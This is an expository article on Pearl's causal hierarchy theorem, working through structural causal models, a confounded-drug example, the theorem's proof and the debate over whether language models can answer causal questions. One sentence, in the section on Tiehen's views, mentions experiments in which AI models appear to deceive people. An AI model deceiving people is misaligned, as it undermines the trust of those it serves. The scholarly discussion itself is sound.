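# The causal hierarchy theorem and what models can learn from observational data

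## What are the three layers of causal questions?

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved the causal hierarchy theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. It states that data from observing a system do not in general determine what would happen if someone acted on it, and that data from experiments do not in general determine what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. Researchers often cite the theorem about language models, the programs behind chatbots, because these learn from a fixed body of text and cannot act on the things it describes while learning. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Causal Parrots* that the theorem "certainly seems to imply" that no increase in data or model size will ever yield causal inference, but then questioned that reading.

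The theorem rests on a division of questions into three layers: what one observes, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened otherwise. *The Book of Why* (2018), a popular book by Pearl, the computer scientist who devised the layers, and the science writer Mackenzie, illustrates the first two with a shop that sells toothpaste and dental floss. A layer 1 question is how likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to buy floss as well. The shop can answer this from its sales records by calculating the share of toothpaste buyers who also bought floss. A layer 2 question is what would happen to floss sales if the shop doubled the price of toothpaste. The records are unreliable for answering this, even if they include weeks when toothpaste cost twice as much, because the price may have been high in those weeks due to a shortage that led every other shop to raise its price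 too. If the manager doubles the price when there is no shortage, the shop may lose customers to the one next door.

Layer 3 questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, if someone takes an aspirin and their headache goes away, would it have gone away without the aspirin? Nobody can go back and withhold the aspirin, and a trial on other people gives only the average effect of aspirin on similar people.

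### One model, three kinds of answer

To make these differences exact, Bareinboim and colleagues use a structural causal model (SCM), which has four parts. The observed variables are those that appear in the data. The unobserved inputs stand for everything outside the model that affects the observed variables. Each observed variable has an equation that determines its value from some of the inputs and some of the other observed variables. The fourth part is a probability distribution over the inputs. The equations cannot be circular, so once the inputs have values, the observed variables can be computed one after another. The equations are deterministic, so all the randomness in the model comes from the inputs.

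Their smallest example is a game with two dice. The dice are the unobserved inputs, and a player sees only their sum, X, and their difference, Y. To answer a layer 1 question, we work out X and Y for each of the 36 equally likely rolls and add up the probabilities of the rolls that fit. Six rolls give a difference of zero, so P(Y = 0) is 1/6. Only one roll, a double one, gives a sum of 2, and its difference is zero. So P(Y = 0 | X = 2), the probability of a zero difference given that the player sees a sum of 2, is 1.

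An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. It replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations and the distribution over the inputs unchanged. In the dice game, do(X = 2) means that someone reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show. The equation for Y does not contain X, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) is still 1/6, whereas observing a sum of 2 without intervening makes a difference of zero certain.

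Replacing the equation cuts X off from whatever normally determines it, so any resulting change in Y must have come through X. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, use the example of aspirin. People take it because of its taste, family advice or lack of time, but these reasons don't matter when predicting the effect of a new decision to take one. A randomised trial physically cuts X off from its usual causes by replacing people's reasons for taking the treatment with a lottery.

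A counterfactual requires two versions of the equations, the original and the altered one, run on the same unobserved inputs so that both runs describe the same case. Balke and Pearl, in *Counterfactual Probabilities* (1994), give an example in which the answer depends on those inputs. Suppose that Bob goes to 90% of the parties Ann goes to and stays away from 90% of those she misses. Tonight neither came. Would Bob have come if Ann had? If Bob's exceptions are due to illness or a deadline, the answer is 90%. If they are all due to anger at Ann, which makes him do the opposite of whatever she does, the answer is 100%, because Bob stayed away when Ann did, so he wasn't angry tonight and would have come if she had. Both accounts fit the same 90% figures, but they differ in what the unobserved inputs are and in how Bob's equation uses them.

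A complete SCM thus fixes the answers at all three layers. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) points out that anyone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer interventional ones. For example, we can predict what will happen if we double the price by asking what would happen had the price been double. Similarly, anyone who can answer interventional questions can answer observational ones by leaving out the action. In general, being able to answer questions at a lower layer is not enough to answer those at a higher one.

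### A drug that looks helpful

Bareinboim and colleagues work through an invented medical case that gives a different verdict at each layer. The model has three observed variables: whether a patient has a certain symptom, hypertension (Z), whether the patient takes a drug (X), and whether the patient survives a disease (Y). It has four unobserved inputs, each of them yes-or-no and independent of the rest. One is natural resistance to the disease, which a quarter of patients have. The other three supply the remaining variation, one for each equation. In words, the equations come to this:

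- Symptom: 95% of resistant patients have it, and nobody else does.
- Drug: in 90% of cases doctors give the drug to a patient with the symptom and withhold it from a patient without. In the other 10% they do the opposite.
- Survival: with the drug, every resistant patient lives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients live, and 30% of the others.

So the drug adds 30 percentage points to a resistant patient's chance of survival and takes 30 points off everyone else's.

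Four yes-or-no inputs make 16 combinations. The most common, with a probability of about 0.45, is a patient who lacks resistance and has "yes" for the other three inputs. This patient has no symptom, gets no drug and dies. Across 10,000 patients, the 16 combinations produce the following totals.

| | Took the drug | Of these, survived | Went without | Of these, survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
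| Resistant (2,500) | 2,150 | 2,150 | 350 | 245 |
| Not resistant (7,500) | 750 | 0 | 6,750 | 2,025 |
| All (10,000) | 2,900 | 2,150 | 7,100 | 2,270 |

The hospital's records do not include resistance, so a researcher comparing treated with untreated patients can use only the bottom row. Of the 2,900 treated patients, 2,150 survived, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is about 0.74. Of the 7,100 untreated patients, 2,270 survived, so P(Y = 1 | X = 0) is about 0.32. These are layer 1 quantities, and based on them the drug appears very effective.

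For layer 2, suppose a health official orders the drug for everyone. This replaces the doctors' equation in the model with the constant X = 1. All 2,500 resistant patients live and the other 7,500 die, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.25. If the official bans the drug instead, 1,750 resistant patients and 2,250 of the others live, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) is 0.40. The survival rate is 15 percentage points lower when everyone is treated than when no one is, even though in the records it was 42 points higher for treated patients than for untreated ones.

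The reversal comes from who gets the drug. Doctors mostly prescribe it based on the symptom, which only resistant patients have. 74% of the treated are resistant, against 5% of the untreated, so comparing the two groups in the records largely means comparing resistant people with everyone else. Resistance is a confounder here, a common cause of two variables that can make them correlate even if neither affects the other. It influences treatment through the symptom and survival directly.

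Collecting more of the same records does not remove the problem. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) begins with a similar example from farming. Farmers insist on choosing which plots to fumigate against eelworms, based on last year's eelworm numbers, which the investigator does not know. This biases estimates of fumigation's effect on the oat crop "regardless of sample size". A confounder can also make two things correlate when neither affects the other. In an example from Shpitser and Pearl, a gene that both inclined people to smoke and gave them cancer would make smoking and cancer correlate even if smoking were harmless. In the drug case, the confounder is strong enough to make a drug that is harmful on average look beneficial.

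A layer 3 question is whether the 4,830 patients who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it. The probability that they would have is written P(Yₓ₌₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0), where Yₓ₌₁ is survival in the version of the model with X set to 1, and the part after the bar records what in fact happened. To compute it, one keeps only the combinations of inputs that led to no drug and death, then runs them through the equations again with X = 1. The patients who live in the second run are the resistant ones, 105 of the 4,830, or about 2%, so the lack of treatment made no difference for nearly all of these patients. Of the 2,270 who went without the drug and lived, only 245 were resistant, so the other 89% would have died had they taken it.

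The same method applies to the 2,900 patients who did take the drug. Of these, 74% lived, and about 60% would have lived without it. The drug does harm on average, but on balance it helped the patients these doctors gave it to, and Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that the doctors knew what they were doing. The totals support this conclusion, since 4,420 of the 10,000 patients survive under the doctors' practice, compared with 4,000 if nobody takes the drug and 2,500 if everybody does. Someone who had only the result of a randomised trial might well have withdrawn the drug. Then 645 resistant patients whom the drug now saves would have died, and 225 others whom it now kills would have lived, a net loss of 420 lives in 10,000.

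Bareinboim and colleagues note that no experiment could measure the 2% figure directly, since nobody can revive the dead patients and treat them. Researchers long believed the same of every layer 3 quantity. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) examine which layer 3 quantities an experimenter can sample, and the 60% figure is one of them. It describes how patients whom doctors would choose to treat fare without treatment, so an experimenter could measure it by recording each doctor's choice and then assigning the drug at random. In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim (2025) contrast this with the probability that a patient would live with the treatment and die without it, which is 7.5% in the drug model. No randomised experiment can measure that probability, because it depends on both outcomes for the same person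 and only one can be observed.

### Where the ladder came from

The idea of an intervention as a change to an equation is older than the three layers. In a 1995 paper, Pearl credited the economists Strotz and Wold, who wrote in 1960 of "wiping out" equations, and used their idea to develop a general method for working out the effects of actions from diagrams and data. He wrote an intervention as set(X = x), which later became do(X = x). Pearl then described the three layers in the first chapter of *Causality* (2000), and a two-page note, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, later put them in a table for researchers who had missed the distinction. By 2008, Shpitser and Pearl were treating the layers as a formal hierarchy and working out when information from one layer, together with a diagram of what affects what, is enough to answer a question in the next.

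Pearl and Mackenzie introduced the scheme to the wider public in 2018 as the Ladder of Causation, with steps named seeing, doing and imagining. Bareinboim and colleagues renamed it the Pearl Causal Hierarchy in 2020. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) reproduces the table of layers with a column for machine learning. That column places learning from a fixed set of examples at layer 1 and multi-armed bandits, programs that try out options and observe the reward from each, at layer 2.

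## What does the causal hierarchy theorem prove?

The drug example has an answer at every layer because it comes with a full set of equations. Researchers usually have only records or experimental results, which many different SCMs may fit. The causal hierarchy theorem concerns how much those SCMs can differ in everything else. Bareinboim and colleagues released it as a technical report in July 2020 and published it in 2022 as a chapter of *Probabilistic and Causal Inference*, a book on Pearl's work.

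The theorem covers SCMs with finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many possible values, and no circular equations. It allows hidden common causes, so two equations may share an unobserved input, and unobserved inputs may depend on one another. The equations can otherwise take any form.

### When one layer fixes the next

Two models agree at a layer if every question at that layer has the same answer in both. For a given true model, a higher layer collapses to a lower one if every SCM with the same observed variables that agrees with the true model at the lower layer also agrees with it at the higher one. If layer 2 collapsed to layer 1, a researcher could use any model that reproduced the observational data to compute the correct effect of every intervention, even if the model's equations were wrong. If layer 3 collapsed to layer 2, controlled experiments would be enough to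 answer every counterfactual question.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a simple system in which layer 3 does collapse to layer 2. A fair coin sets X, and Y copies X. In experiments on this system, Y always takes whatever value the experimenter gives X. Any model that matches those results must therefore have Y copy X in every case, so all such models imply the same counterfactuals. Observational data alone would not be enough even here, because it would look the same if the same coin set both X and Y directly, and then changing X would not affect Y.

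According to the theorem, a collapse occurs in almost no models. To define "almost no" precisely, Bareinboim and colleagues treat models that agree at layer 3 as one, and represent each as a point in a space whose coordinates are probabilities. They measure sets of these points with Lebesgue measure, which extends ordinary volume to any number of dimensions. The set of points where any collapse occurs has measure zero, just as a line drawn on paper has no area. So a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of having a collapse.

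The word "almost" matters only for layers 2 and 3, because layer 2 never collapses to layer 1. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) makes the same distinction. For every model, there is another that matches it on observations but differs on interventions. For a few exceptional models, however, any model that matches them on interventions also matches them on counterfactuals.

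### Three models of one trial

Bareinboim and colleagues show both gaps with an example that uses two fair coins. X is whether a patient gets a treatment, and Y is whether the patient lives. Each of the four combinations of X and Y makes up a quarter of the records, so treatment and survival are unrelated in the records, and at least three models fit them.

- No effect: the first coin decides who gets the treatment and the second decides who lives.
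- Missed benefit: patients get the treatment only when the coins match. If the first coin is heads, the patient lives either way. If both are tails, the patient dies either way. If the first is tails and the second is heads, the treatment would save the patient, but the coins don't match, so this patient never gets it.
- Help and harm: the first coin decides who gets the treatment. If the second is heads, the patient lives only with the treatment, and if it is tails, only without it.

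| Model | Survival if all are treated | Survival if none are treated | Chance that a treated patient who died would have lived untreated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No effect | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Missed benefit | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Help and harm | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Someone with only the records cannot tell whether P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1/2 or 3/4. A randomised trial would settle that, but if it gave 1/2 in both arms, it would not distinguish the no-effect model from the help-and-harm model. A patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway under the no-effect model, but was killed by the treatment under the help-and-harm model.

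### How the proof works

The first half of the proof shows that every model has a rival that produces the same records but gives different answers about interventions. If some intervention in the true model has an effect, the rival has a single unobserved input that sets all the observed variables at once, with the same frequencies as in the records, so none of them affects any other. In the drug example, survival in this rival is 44.2% whether an official orders the drug, bans it or does nothing. If no intervention in the true model has an effect, the rival has one that the records cannot show. In the missed-benefit model, for example, the treatment helps only patients who never get it.

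The second half of the proof has to change some counterfactuals without changing the result of any experiment. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives a small example. Suppose that half of all patients live whether or not they get a treatment, and the other half die either way. Now change the example so that 1% of all patients, taken from the first half, live only if treated, and another 1%, taken from the second half, live only if untreated. Survival is still 50% with the treatment and 50% without it, but the share of patients whom the treatment would save has risen from zero to 1%. Bareinboim and colleagues use a similar swap for models in general. It works as long as the probabilities leave room for such a change, which they do in nearly all models.

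Counting the free numbers in a small model shows why. Ibeling and Icard prove that any SCM has an equivalent in which the unobserved input only determines which fixed rule each variable follows. Take two yes-or-no variables, where X may affect Y but not the reverse. X has two possible values, and Y can respond to X in four ways: always yes, always no, the same as X, or the opposite of X. That makes eight types of case, whose probabilities add up to 1, so seven of them are free. Observational records determine three independent quantities, and experiments that set X to each of its values determine two more, which leaves two undetermined. Experiments can determine these only if certain probabilities are exactly 0 or 1, and the models that meet this condition have zero volume in the space of possible models.

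### What observational data can still settle

When a layer does not collapse, at least one question at that layer cannot be answered exactly from lower-layer data. Other questions at that layer may still have exact answers, and the data may limit the range of possible answers even when they don't determine a single one.

In the drug example, suppose the official orders the drug for all 10,000 patients. Nothing changes for the 2,900 who took it anyway, of whom 2,150 lived. The records don't show how the other 7,100 would do on the drug, so anywhere from none to all of them might live. The survival rate under the order, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), must therefore lie between 0.215 and 0.925. By the same reasoning, the survival rate under a ban must lie between 0.227 and 0.517. The drug's average effect could then be anything from a loss of 30 percentage points to a gain of 70. The true effect is a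 loss of 15. For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so without further assumptions the records can't establish whether a treatment helps or harms on average.

Assumptions can close the gap completely. Suppose the researcher has the causal diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables enter which equations. It has an arrow from the symptom to the drug and another from the drug to survival, and it marks a hidden common cause of the symptom and survival. According to this diagram, nothing links the doctors' decision to survival except the drug itself and the symptom. Among patients with the same symptom status, who gets the drug is then as good as random. The researcher can compare treated and untreated patients within each group and average the results, weighting each group by its share of all patients:

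| | Share of patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symptom | 0.2375 | 1 | 0.7 |
| No symptom | 0.7625 | 0.0164 | 0.3066 |

If everyone got the drug, survival would be 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25. If no one did, it would be 0.2375 × 0.7 + 0.7625 × 0.3066 = 0.40. These are the true layer 2 values, and every number in the table comes from the hospital's records.

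This is an example of identification, which means deriving a unique higher-layer answer from lower-layer data and stated assumptions. It uses a method called adjustment, whose general formula is P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z), where the sum runs over the values of Z. The formula is valid if X does not affect Z and Z blocks every path in the diagram that links X to Y through an arrow into X. We cannot confirm from the records that the diagram is right. If doctors could also recognise resistant patients in some other way, the same formula would give a wrong answer.

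Even with the correct diagram, observational data sometimes don't determine the effect of an intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two models in which X affects Y and the two also share a hidden cause. The models have the same diagram and the same observational data, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. If there are no hidden common causes, the diagram and the observational data always determine the effect of every intervention. If there are some, Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do, is enough to derive the effect whenever the diagram and data determine it.

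Data can also help to find the diagram. Causal discovery methods often assume faithfulness, which means that any independence between variables in the data follows from the shape of the diagram and isn't a coincidence, such as two effects exactly cancelling out. Suppose that X and Y are correlated, but become independent once the value of Z is known. Under faithfulness, no arrow joins X and Y. The influence could run from X through Z to Y, or from Y through Z to X. If each variable in the chain copies the one before it with a 10% error rate, then setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with a probability of 82% in the first case and 50% in the second, even though the observational data are identical. Causal discovery from observational data therefore often yields only part of a diagram.

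Ibeling and Icard point out that observational data are enough to learn any model if the variables are continuous, the equations are linear, the noise is not Gaussian and there are no hidden common causes. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares the true model with every possible SCM. An assumption rules out some of those SCMs, which may include the ones that fit the same observational data but give different causal answers. Bareinboim and colleagues write that their theorem is "not to be understood as a general impossibility result" for causal inference, and they spend much of the chapter on how to identify effects from diagrams.

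### Why more data or a bigger network is not enough

The theorem assumes the researcher already knows the exact probability of every combination of observed values, which is what an infinite number of records would give. Collecting more records brings a real researcher closer to that knowledge but never beyond it. In the two-coin example, data from a billion patients would show more precisely that each combination makes up a quarter of cases, but all three models predict that. More computing power doesn't help either, because the data are compatible with several answers.

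The theorem also holds for neural models. A large enough neural network can approximate any function, and an SCM is made of functions, so a network can represent a system's true equations. But it can represent the rivals' equations too, and *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, 2021) shows that training on observational data can't distinguish them, because they all fit equally well. Xia's solution is to build constraints from a causal diagram into the network. An algorithm then checks whether the data and the constraints together determine a given effect, and estimates the effect if they do.

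*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the causal hierarchy theorem to models that summarise a detailed system with fewer, coarser variables. Matching the system's observational data almost never guarantees that such a model also matches the effects of interventions.

### How much does "almost all" mean?

A set of models with measure zero may still describe real systems, because real systems are not drawn at random from the space of possible models. Ibeling and Icard note that layer 3 collapses to layer 2 in any fully deterministic model. Such models have measure zero, yet engineers design devices such as logic circuits to work this way.

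The theorem also does not give the size of the gap between layers. Suppose that 99% of treated patients in a trial recover and 1% of untreated patients do. The share of patients who would recover with the treatment but not without it must then be between 98% and 99%. Layer 3 has not collapsed, because the trial does not determine this share exactly, but the remaining uncertainty is only one percentage point. In the two-coin trial, where half of the patients in each arm survive, the corresponding share could be anything from 0 to 50%.

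Bareinboim and colleagues' result also depends on the choice of measure. It holds for any smooth distribution over models, but someone who thinks that real mechanisms tend to be simple or deterministic will not accept a smooth one. Ibeling and Icard prove a version that replaces the measure with a topology, which describes which models lie close together. In theirs, two models are close if their probabilities are. They show that the cases in which layer 3 collapses to layer 2 form a "meager" set, which is made up of pieces so thin that every region of the space contains a smaller region free of any given piece. This version depends on the choice of topology, but theirs has a practical meaning. With it, the theorem implies that nobody could ever verify a collapse statistically, even with samples from every possible experiment. In the system where Y copies X, for example, no finite number of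 trials can rule out that Y differs from X once in a billion cases.

Experiments therefore cannot verify any assumption strong enough to derive all counterfactuals from experiments. Ibeling and Icard's version also covers infinitely many variables, and it holds even if the researcher knows the order in which the variables take their values.

Arguments from measure zero can also support causal inference. For any given diagram, the models that violate faithfulness have measure zero, and researchers sometimes defend the faithfulness assumption this way. Anyone who dismisses collapse as negligible only because it has measure zero should find it hard to object to that defense. Ibeling and Icard think it reasonable to ask for further justification before ruling out one small set of models and not another.

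### Measuring the gap

As the drug example showed, special experiments can be used to estimate some layer 3 quantities. Yang and Bareinboim recently defined two collections of such quantities between layers 2 and 3, which they number 2.25 and 2.5, along with diagram-based models whose assumptions experimenters can test. This is compatible with the theorem, because these experiments produce layer 3 data. Models higher in their ordering can be used to answer more questions, but their assumptions are harder to test.

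*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures, in bits, how much causal information is missing from observational records. In one construction, a fair coin sets a root variable, and 20 other variables, in two layers of ten, all match it. The records show only that all 21 variables are always equal. Each first-layer variable may or may not have an arrow to each second-layer variable, so there are 100 possible arrows and 2¹⁰⁰ possible diagrams. Switching off a first-layer variable also switches off the second-layer variables it points to, so each diagram implies different experimental results. If the true diagram is picked at random, a method that uses only the records has at most a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of predicting all these results correctly, but ten well-chosen experiments reveal every arrow. In constructions like this one, the missing information grows with the square of the number of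 variables.

These systems are built to be hard, and Emadi also shows how much assumptions reduce the missing information. If the unobserved inputs are independent and every combination of values can occur, knowing the diagram reduces the missing information about interventions on single variables to a constant number of bits, however many variables there are. If faithfulness is assumed instead of a known diagram, the missing information in the worst case still grows, but only slightly faster than the number of variables.

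In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) start from the models that fit the data and check whether they agree on the interventions that matter. If two of these models disagree on 40% of interventions, a learner's answers must be wrong on at least 20% of interventions under one of the two, and more observational data cannot lower that figure. Their method picks an intervention on which the remaining models disagree, carries it out, and discards the models that predicted the wrong result. It stops when the remaining models agree on every permitted intervention up to a chosen cost. If the true model was among the initial candidates, all the remaining models are right about those interventions, even though nobody knows which model is true.

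The method was tested on image classifiers trained on pictures of three digits in which ink colour tracked digit size. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new pictures of the same kind, but when single digits were edited, their outputs differed from labels based on the digits' shapes in 26% of cases. The method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what a network was responding to. The guarantee depends on the true model being among the candidates. When a network bypassed a component that every candidate relied on, some certificates were wrong with no sign of the error, and a further check with 20 random interventions detected only 69% of these.

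## Does the theorem show that language models cannot reason about causes?

The argument from the theorem to language models runs as follows:

1. A language model learns at most the distribution of its training data, that is, which text tends to follow which.
2. That distribution is layer 1 information, because the model only reads the text and never acts on anything.
3. Layer 1 information does not determine the answers to questions at layers 2 and 3.
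4. So a language model cannot answer causal questions.

The theorem proves that layer 1 does not determine the higher layers. The other premises are claims about language models and need separate support.

### Who has made the argument

Pearl (2018) made the argument about machine learning in general in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*, two years before the theorem appeared. He wrote that nobody can infer the effects of interventions from passive observation, "regardless of how big the data", and that this is why systems based only on associations cannot reason about new actions. He added that a cleverer training goal would not help, because a system stays at layer 1 as long as it optimises some property of the observed data.

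Zečević and colleagues list the theorem among three reasons to think that language models "are not causal". The other two are that the models learn from text instead of physical measurements, and that they contain no explicit causal assumptions.

The philosopher Tiehen starts from this argument in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*. In his example, church records from Murcia, Spain, for 1600 to 1836 show that the probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the local church had prayed for it in the previous month. The correlation alone fits both the theory that prayer brings rain and the theory that droughts lead people to pray and also tend to end in rain. Tiehen concludes that a learner must start with causal assumptions it did not learn from data, and that standard language models have none. He infers that they cannot have a theory of mind, which he takes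 to be a causal theory of how beliefs and desires produce behaviour. Without one, he argues, they cannot intend to change what a listener believes, so they cannot assert anything. A church's chatbot might write "Please God, make it rain" at the right moments, but on his view it would not be praying.

Bai (2025) restates the argument in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, a long treatise on information theory. He writes that a language model trained only on passive text cannot carry out genuine interventions or counterfactual reasoning. In his account, the model can produce sentences that read like causal reasoning because it has learned how people write about causes, but people still have to supply the causal assumptions.

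### What the text is about

Which layer data belong to depends on the system they describe. The variables in the drug example's hospital records are the symptom, the drug and survival, while the variables in a collection of texts are words. Text is layer 1 data about writing, so it does not in general determine what people would have written if a publisher had banned a certain word. But people mostly ask chatbots about things like drugs and prices, and a text can contain the answers to those questions. Suppose a journal reports that a trial assigned the drug at random, and that 25% of patients survived with it and 40% without. A language model in training learns to predict the words of this report as it would any other text, but the report contains the layer 2 answer that the hospital's records could not give on their own.

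Pearl accepted this point in an interview for *Amstat News*, the magazine of the American Statistical Association (Mackenzie, 2023, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*). He said that ChatGPT had made him reconsider his proof that observational studies cannot answer causal questions, because he had not allowed for training text that contains causal information. He said the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore because the data is text".

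Pearl had tried ChatGPT on a story from *The Book of Why*. A captain signals two soldiers to fire, both obey, and the prisoner dies. Pearl asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had held his fire. ChatGPT at first remarked, among other things, that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, it answered that the prisoner would still be dead, because the second soldier would have fired on the same signal and one shot is enough. Pearl gave this an A+. The book prints the story and its answer, so the exchange doesn't show whether ChatGPT worked the answer out or remembered it.

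Pearl still objected, telling Mackenzie that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own, meaning no structure into which it can fit new knowledge. He said that someone who asked it about inoculations, in a problem with the same causal structure as the firing squad, would have to prompt it again from scratch. He may have been right about the ChatGPT of 2023, but this is a prediction about how a program generalises, and the theorem doesn't establish it. Researchers can test it by putting the same causal structure into new stories.

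Pearl returned to the subject in January 2026, in a podcast conversation with Harris (2026) titled *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*. He said that language models summarise models of the world that people have written, instead of discovering such models from data. Language models learn about treatments from doctors who have already interpreted the hospital data and have a model of the disease. Harris asked whether these systems could also be given the data itself. Pearl replied that the limits of the ladder would then apply, and that scaling up cannot overcome them. This position is narrower than his 2018 one because it concerns discovery from raw data, where the theorem does support him. He also said that language models have not brought human-level AI much closer, but the theorem does not settle that claim.

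Anyone who relies on text to learn about causes has to assume that its authors are broadly reliable, and the theorem leaves room for such assumptions. Without this one, someone could try to rescue the original argument by treating the world and the texts about it as one large system. A thousand articles reporting that a drug is harmful might come from a world in which trials found harm, or from one in which every author is mistaken, and the articles alone cannot rule out the second possibility. Zečević and colleagues make a related point, that a model which learns from Wikipedia will learn its false statements along with the true ones. But a medical student with a textbook also has to assume that its authors are broadly reliable. Pearl himself compared ChatGPT's situation to learning from teachers who cannot experiment and who learned from other teachers who had learned from books, and he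 thought one could learn a lot about causes that way.

### Chocolate, Nobel prizes and parrots

Zečević and colleagues call causal information in text a "loop hole" in the theorem, and explain it with a well-known correlation. Countries that eat more chocolate per person also tend to have more Nobel laureates per person. In their simplified model, three fair coin flips determine a country's wealth, chocolate consumption and number of laureates. The first makes the country rich or poor. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if the second coin lands heads, and has many laureates if the third does. A poor country neither eats a lot of chocolate nor has many laureates.

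Half of all countries are rich and half of those have many laureates, so the overall chance of many laureates is 1/4. Every country that eats a lot of chocolate is rich, so among these countries the chance is 1/2. But if every government imposed high chocolate consumption, no country would become richer, and the chance would stay at 1/4. We couldn't learn this from records of chocolate and laureates, because they would look the same if chocolate itself raised the chance of many laureates from 1/6 to 1/2.

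Now suppose that a text gives the causal diagram, in which wealth affects both chocolate and laureates but chocolate does not affect laureates. A reader who also knows the overall figure of 1/4 can work out that imposing chocolate would leave it at 1/4. Zečević and colleagues describe the source of such texts as a "meta SCM", a model whose observed variables are causal facts about another model. Someone who only observes the meta SCM can therefore answer layer 2 questions about the other model.

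"Causal Parrots" conjectures that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. The paper calls such a model a "causal parrot". Proving the conjecture would require identifying where the causal facts in the training data came from, showing that those facts are the best answers by the training measure, and showing that models do give them. The paper admits that the first two are "arguably infeasible or at least fiendishly difficult to validate", and it tests only the last.

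The conjecture is much stronger than the chocolate example supports. In the example, the reader reasons from assumptions, combining a diagram in the text with a number to get an answer that the text did not contain. Correct answers to test questions are also weak evidence for the conjecture, because a model that reasoned well would give them too.

Their experiments are now mainly of historical interest. In one, they gave models chains such as "A causes B, B causes C" and asked whether A causes C. GPT-3 got 45% of 20 questions right, and 100% when the prompt included worked examples. GPT-4 got 100% without examples, but the questions may have been in its training data, since an earlier version of the paper was online before GPT-4 was trained. For comparison, answering "yes" every time would have scored 75%.

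A smaller test is harder to explain as parroting. It asked six questions about causal chains of invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-3 got none right and GPT-4 got all six right. The researchers did not list this test among those GPT-4 might have seen. If GPT-4 had not seen the test, it could not have been reciting a fact about Quabs. It may well have learned from text how causal chains work, but it would still have had to apply this to new terms.

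They also tested recall by asking about every pair of variables in six published causal diagrams without supplying any data. The results were poor. GPT-3's diagrams changed with the wording of the question, and GPT-4 was no better overall. One diagram included whether two people named John and Mary make a phone call after an earthquake, and GPT-4 replied that it had no information about them.

### Causal words and causal understanding

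In *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, Tiehen himself gives a reason why the theorem does not prevent correct answers, which is that causal words can be observed even if causes cannot. A system confined to layer 1 can learn which counterfactual sentences tend to accompany a description of a firing squad and use this to answer questions. He therefore expects language models to eventually pass Pearl's "mini-Turing test", in which a machine hears a simple story and answers causal questions about it. He thinks this would reveal a fault in the test, because the machine would depend entirely on people who can act and imagine and who have written about doing so.

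Tiehen's paper on speech acts uses the same idea to explain why language models do well on tests of theory of mind. In the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" appears in the text just as "crying" does, so a model can learn how the two words are associated without inferring a hidden state. He adds that if a model really understood minds, it would constantly use that understanding to threaten, plead and deceive. He sees little sign of this, though he grants that experiments in which models appear to deceive people are relevant.

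Once he allows that a model can answer correctly, the dispute is about what counts as understanding. The theorem can't settle that, because it concerns which answers the data determine, whatever mechanism computes them. It also allows causal assumptions to be learned, as long as they come from something other than layer 1 data on the variables in question. For the prayers in Murcia, a book on meteorology would supply them, and a language model can be trained on that book. Tiehen cites Pearl's *Amstat News* interview as extending the limit to language models. In the interview, Pearl denies that ChatGPT has a causal model, but he also says that the restrictions no longer hold for text.

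### Prompts, trials and tools

A user can also put the assumptions in the prompt. If the prompt includes the causal diagram of the drug example and the hospital's figures, the survival rate when everyone takes the drug can be calculated by adjustment as 0.25. The model may miscalculate, but the prompt contains enough information to determine the answer. The firing squad story also includes the necessary assumptions about who obeys whom and what a shot does.

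The premise that language models learn only from passive data has also become less accurate. Developers now also train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something and receives a reward that depends on the result. Many models can run code and use other software. When a model deletes a line from a program and the program crashes, the model has observed the result of an intervention.

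Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning puts a machine at "level one and three-fourths". After many games of chess, a program can learn that one move leads to checkmate more often than another. According to Pearl, it cannot infer anything from this about a third move it has never tried, or work out the effect of doing two things together if it has only done them separately. It would need a causal model for that.

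Bai is more sceptical, arguing that reinforcement learning combined with search can at most imitate the causal reasoning already present in human writing. This is plausible for a model that only searches through its own possible outputs, because it gets no new information about the world. It doesn't apply to a model that runs its code, because whether the program crashes depends on the program and the computer, not on what people have written about them. But such trials provide layer 2 data only about the systems the model acts on, so debugging programs doesn't teach it what a drug does to patients.

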